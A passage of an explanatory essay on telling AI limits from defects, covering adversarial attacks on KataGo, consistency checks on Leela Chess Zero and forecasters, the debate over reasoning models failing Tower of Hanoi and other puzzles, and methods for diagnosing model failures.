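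KataGo's developers learn from its losses, so perhaps it is fairer to compare the attackers with the whole process of retraining. Each known attack eventually stops working, but the strategy of training a new attacker against the latest version kept succeeding in the experiments by Tseng and colleagues. Nobody knows whether it would succeed forever. If it did, using a fraction of the compute used for the defence, the retraining process would be exploitable as well. Tseng and colleagues think that enough practice against a large enough variety of attacks might remove the vulnerability.

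Under bounded optimality, whether KataGo's blind spot is a defect depends on its likely opponents. If it plays only people who are trying to play good Go, time spent practising against rings may make it slightly weaker overall, and the best program for its hardware could have the blind spot. Once the trick is public, likely opponents include people who use it. A version that resists the known attacks and is nearly as strong otherwise would then do better on the same hardware, so the unpatched blind spot would be a defect.

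### Finding errors without knowing the best move

Wang and colleagues had to build an opponent to expose KataGo's blind spot. It takes less work to check whether a program's answers are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. Leela scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value under the rules of chess. If Leela's scores for the two are far apart, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

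They used four checks. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the position. Playing the best move can't change it either, so Leela's score should stay about the same after the move Leela recommends. If White and Black swap set-ups and the turn passes to the other player, the value stays the same. And if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value.

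| Check | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but sometimes serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force mate. The top row probably looks worse than the others partly because Fluri and colleagues tried seven rotations and reflections of each board and counted the largest difference.

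Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for positions with inconsistent scores found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. As with KataGo, a low error rate in ordinary positions is a poor guide to how many errors a determined opponent can find.

Like Dragonevskiy's traders, these checks miss any error that a program makes consistently. Leela could easily pass the rotation check, for example, by scoring a pawnless position in all eight orientations and using the average. If the scores were 0.9 in four orientations and −0.1 in the other four, Leela would report 0.4 every time, which would be consistent but still wrong if the position was a draw. The eight evaluations would also take time that Leela could have spent looking further ahead. The averaging would be worth doing only if it won more games than the extra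 search, which a consistency check can't measure.

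## Limit or defect in AI reasoning models

Mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi are much easier to detect than those of a strong chess program, which people can often find only with the help of another program. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program of a few lines solves it for any number of disks. In 2025, some leading AI reasoning models made mistakes with eight disks, and researchers disagreed about whether this was a defect in the models' reasoning or a limit created by the way Apple had tested them.

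### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides in a row with one empty square, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there too. Blocks World involves restacking blocks in a given order.

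The models, which included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write out every move without using other programs. A simulator checked the moves, and a single illegal one made the whole answer wrong. As the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy eventually fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Claude also failed at a shorter puzzle, River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, even though it solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31, almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

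On the hardest puzzles, the amount of written reasoning fell most in o3-mini and less in Claude. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Shojaee and colleagues then included a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising because following an algorithm should take much less computation than discovering one.

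That point is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt gave the standard recursive procedure, but weaker for Checker Jumping. The Checker Jumping prompt gave a backtracking search, which tries one move after another and undoes those that lead to a dead end. A model that followed it faithfully would still have had to search for the solution.

### The replies

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat with three seats, but Apple had counted these puzzles as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version of their paper and added that the models were already failing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle.

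A later model did much better. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. The model had little trouble when the boat had two or four seats, and even got 100 pairs across with four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without ever separating an actor from her agent. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and three seats. So the early collapse in River Crossing was specific to the models Apple tested, and larger puzzles weren't always harder.

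Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 15. The solution for eight disks, however, takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models cut their answers short anyway. In one replication, a model broke off its answer, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

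This can explain incomplete answers but not illegal moves. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, then started a new request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution.

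Lawsen's last objection is that the models could solve the puzzle in another form. When he asked several of them for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, they produced correct programs in under 5,000 tokens. He reports "very high accuracy" but ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so producing one is poor evidence of reasoning. Even so, the correct programs make it hard to argue that the models failed because they had no method for the puzzle.

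These objections invalidate the River Crossing results for six or more pairs, but not the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi or the drop in written reasoning. The puzzles also don't establish that the models had reached what Shojaee and colleagues call "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning, since the same failures could come from errors in carrying out a method.

### A million moves without a mistake

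Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning. A model receives a list of common words, each with a number. Each turn, it gets one of the words and has to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group of models, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

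In a test by Sinha and colleagues, a model's error rate rose over successive turns. To find out why, they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and models then made more mistakes on later turns. Larger models did too, but models that wrote out reasoning before each answer did not.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add within one answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't exceed about six. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a failure on a long, simple task shouldn't count as an inability to reason. However, addition is an easier test than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in separate groups, while each position in the Tower depends on the one before.

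Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't write extended reasoning. Each request contained a rule, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the position after it. (One well-known rule arranges the pegs in a circle and alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg and making the only legal move that leaves it alone.)

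For every move, they collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. They threw away answers that were very long or broke the required format, because these were more often wrong. If each answer is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the chance of finishing *s* moves without a mistake is

[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*]^(−*s*),

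where *k* is the lead an answer needs. With one wrong answer in a thousand, voting changes the result for 20 disks completely:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Voting helps only if the mistakes vary from one answer to the next, and here they mostly did. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

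The million moves show that a failure with eight disks needn't come from an inability to make the individual moves. But they aren't evidence that gpt-4.1-mini could have solved the puzzle alone, because people supplied the rule, divided the work and designed the voting. Splitting the puzzle into stages isn't enough to solve it, since Gemini failed even with short stages.

### Puzzles and long tasks in 2026

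Voting is much less effective on Checker Jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, giving it the best strategy and asking for one move per request. With voting, it solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15 and 96 per cent with 16. The puzzle with 16 is longer, so length can't explain the failure at 15. GPT-5.2 consistently chose the wrong move in a few positions, so adding votes didn't correct the error.

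Different models struggled in largely different positions, so the difficulty didn't come only from the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé addressed it by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and by combining plans that started from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with up to 16 checkers a side, and 80 per cent of those with 17.

The Tower of Hanoi seems to be different. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test in which researchers labelled ten disks at random, to rule out memorised solutions, and asked for longer and longer sequences of moves. The collapse in accuracy matched what accumulating small random errors would produce. But such errors can't fully explain Apple's results, since Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten.

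In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again fell sharply once puzzles passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop suggests that a model is matching patterns. This doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, where a system that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right, with independent errors, would solve about 77 per cent of eight-disk puzzles but only about 2 per cent of 12-disk puzzles.

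Long practical tasks remain difficult even for models released later in 2026. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), where models work through a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of 77 tasks. On tasks that involved reconstructing software, half of its early commands in longer runs repeated previous ones, compared with 28 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. These tasks require both planning and execution, and the results don't show which of the two failed. They also don't show how many disks the newest models could manage in Apple's original test.

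### Forecasts that contradict each other

Evaluators can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, but they can immediately check whether a forecaster's answers contradict each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Sudhir, Paleka and colleagues (2024) use the argument from sure loss to measure these contradictions. They treat a model's probabilities as market prices and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee by correcting them.

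In this market, a trader who moves the price of a claim from *a* to *b* gains ln(*b*/*a*) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it is false. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. The trader moves both prices to 0.5. Whatever the weather, one claim is true and the other false, so the total gain is

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.041,

or about four cents. A pair of forecasts fails the check if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. That happens, for example, if the model gives 0.55 to both claims.

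The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Two pairs of probabilities can both add up to 0.96, yet 0.48 and 0.48 pass easily, with a guaranteed profit of 0.0016, while 0.01 and 0.95 fail, with a profit of about 0.016. The added strictness makes sense for rare events, where the difference between 1 per cent and 5 per cent can matter a great deal.

Sudhir and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones. Consistency checks are therefore useful before the outcomes are known, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

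Whether answers of 0.6 and 0.6 are a defect depends on which constraints we take as given. If the model receives each question in a separate request and keeps no record of the other, it can't compare its answers. But a developer could easily ask both questions and adjust the results, so the error is harder to excuse in the forecasting service as a whole than in the model.

### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

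These checks assume that a language model's answers ought to be coherent. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) asks whether they should be and describes two difficulties. First, models learn from text by many people who contradict each other, so it is unclear why a model should have to be logically consistent. Second, the probabilities a model calculates are probabilities of words or parts of words, not degrees of belief in a claim. A model may give "yes" a low probability because "certainly" is a more likely way to begin the same answer.

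They nevertheless conclude that coherence norms apply to some but not all language models. They also propose a way to derive a model's credence in a claim from the probabilities it gives to expressions of assent.

The difficulty about training text is less serious for models further trained to give correct answers. Two contradictory answers can't both be correct, so at least one misses that goal. Cherniak's account of belief also supports requiring some coherence. If a model's answers about the rain had no connection with its answers about the dam, calling either a belief would tell us very little. This gives us reason to expect a model to make easy inferences, but not to be logically omniscient.

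When a model is used as a forecasting service, we may not need to settle whether it has beliefs. A customer who bets on an event at a price of 0.6 and against it at 0.6 will lose money whether or not those numbers reflect the model's credences. We can therefore criticise the published forecasts as incoherent without deciding whether the model itself is irrational.

### Five ways to investigate a failure

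When a model misses an answer that follows from what it was given, we can change the conditions and see whether the failure goes away.

The simplest change is a larger reasoning budget. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best models can reliably follow only five or six linked steps without written reasoning. If such a model fails on twenty steps but succeeds once it can write them out, the failure was a limit of the original conditions. If it still fails, we have learned less, because the new budget may also be too small or the model may not use it. The models in Apple's study mostly stopped well short of their maximum budget, so raising it would probably have made no difference. Longer reasoning may even make results worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes failures on puzzles about rearranging items to longer reasoning, though Sinha and colleagues found that it helped with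 addition.

Changing the answer format can show that a model had already done the necessary work. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems, including some about steel beams under loads that would collapse them. In those cases, one of the requested quantities has no valid value, so the right label is "cannot solve". In separate requests, the models had to calculate only the physical limits.

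| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Possible beams solved (of 20) | Limits calculated precisely enough (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Some answers from the two older Claude models stated that the load was above the limit but were still labeled "solved". Yang and Wang then prepared new designs and asked only whether the load or speed was possible. Opus 5 rejected every impossible design, including those it had accepted in full answers, and rejected no possible ones. This looks like a defect, because the model could make the judgment but its full answers didn't reflect it.

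The form of the question is partly responsible for the failures. Each problem asked for four quantities, three of which were still valid, but allowed only one label for all four. The original problems also didn't state an assumption about the beam's support, and most of the impossible beams would have been possible under a different assumption. But when Yang and Wang stated the assumption, Opus 5 still rejected only four of the 20. Changing the format to ask whether a load is possible can't show that a model would notice a problem unprompted, because the question draws attention to it.

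If we supply the algorithm, we can separate failing to find a method from failing to carry it out. A model that then succeeds hasn't shown that it could have found the method itself. If it fails, the cause may be the version of the algorithm we supplied. The recursive procedure in Apple's prompt requires a model to track several unfinished subtasks, while the rule for alternating moves needs only the current position and the last move. We should try more than one version before concluding that a model can't follow instructions.

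A model with a tool, such as the ability to run programs, can avoid doing long calculations itself. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools from their test. They compare it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to assess their understanding. This is a sensible way to study the model, but a customer who needs a delivery route cares about the whole system, including its tools. If that system ignores a suitable tool, its failure counts as a defect, as with the 40-digit number. However, success with the tool doesn't show how well the model would do without it, and a failure may mean only that the model described the problem to the tool incorrectly.

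Another test is whether a system that uses less computation avoids the mistake. Breadth-first search, which examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on, solves the puzzles in *The Deterministic Horizon* in under a tenth of a second. GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell from 78 per cent at a depth of 10 to 34 per cent at 30. But a search program can't draft a letter or write software. Its success shows that the puzzles take little computation, but it doesn't show that a general model of GPT-4o's size could solve them while remaining as good at everything else.

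A comparison between general models is more informative. Opus 5.5 rejected the impossible beams that Opus 5 accepted, and was just as good at solving the possible ones. Opus 5's errors are therefore hard to defend as a trade-off for its other abilities, unless the newer model needed much more computation. Even then, a developer could have Opus 5 check whether a beam is possible before it attempts the full problem.
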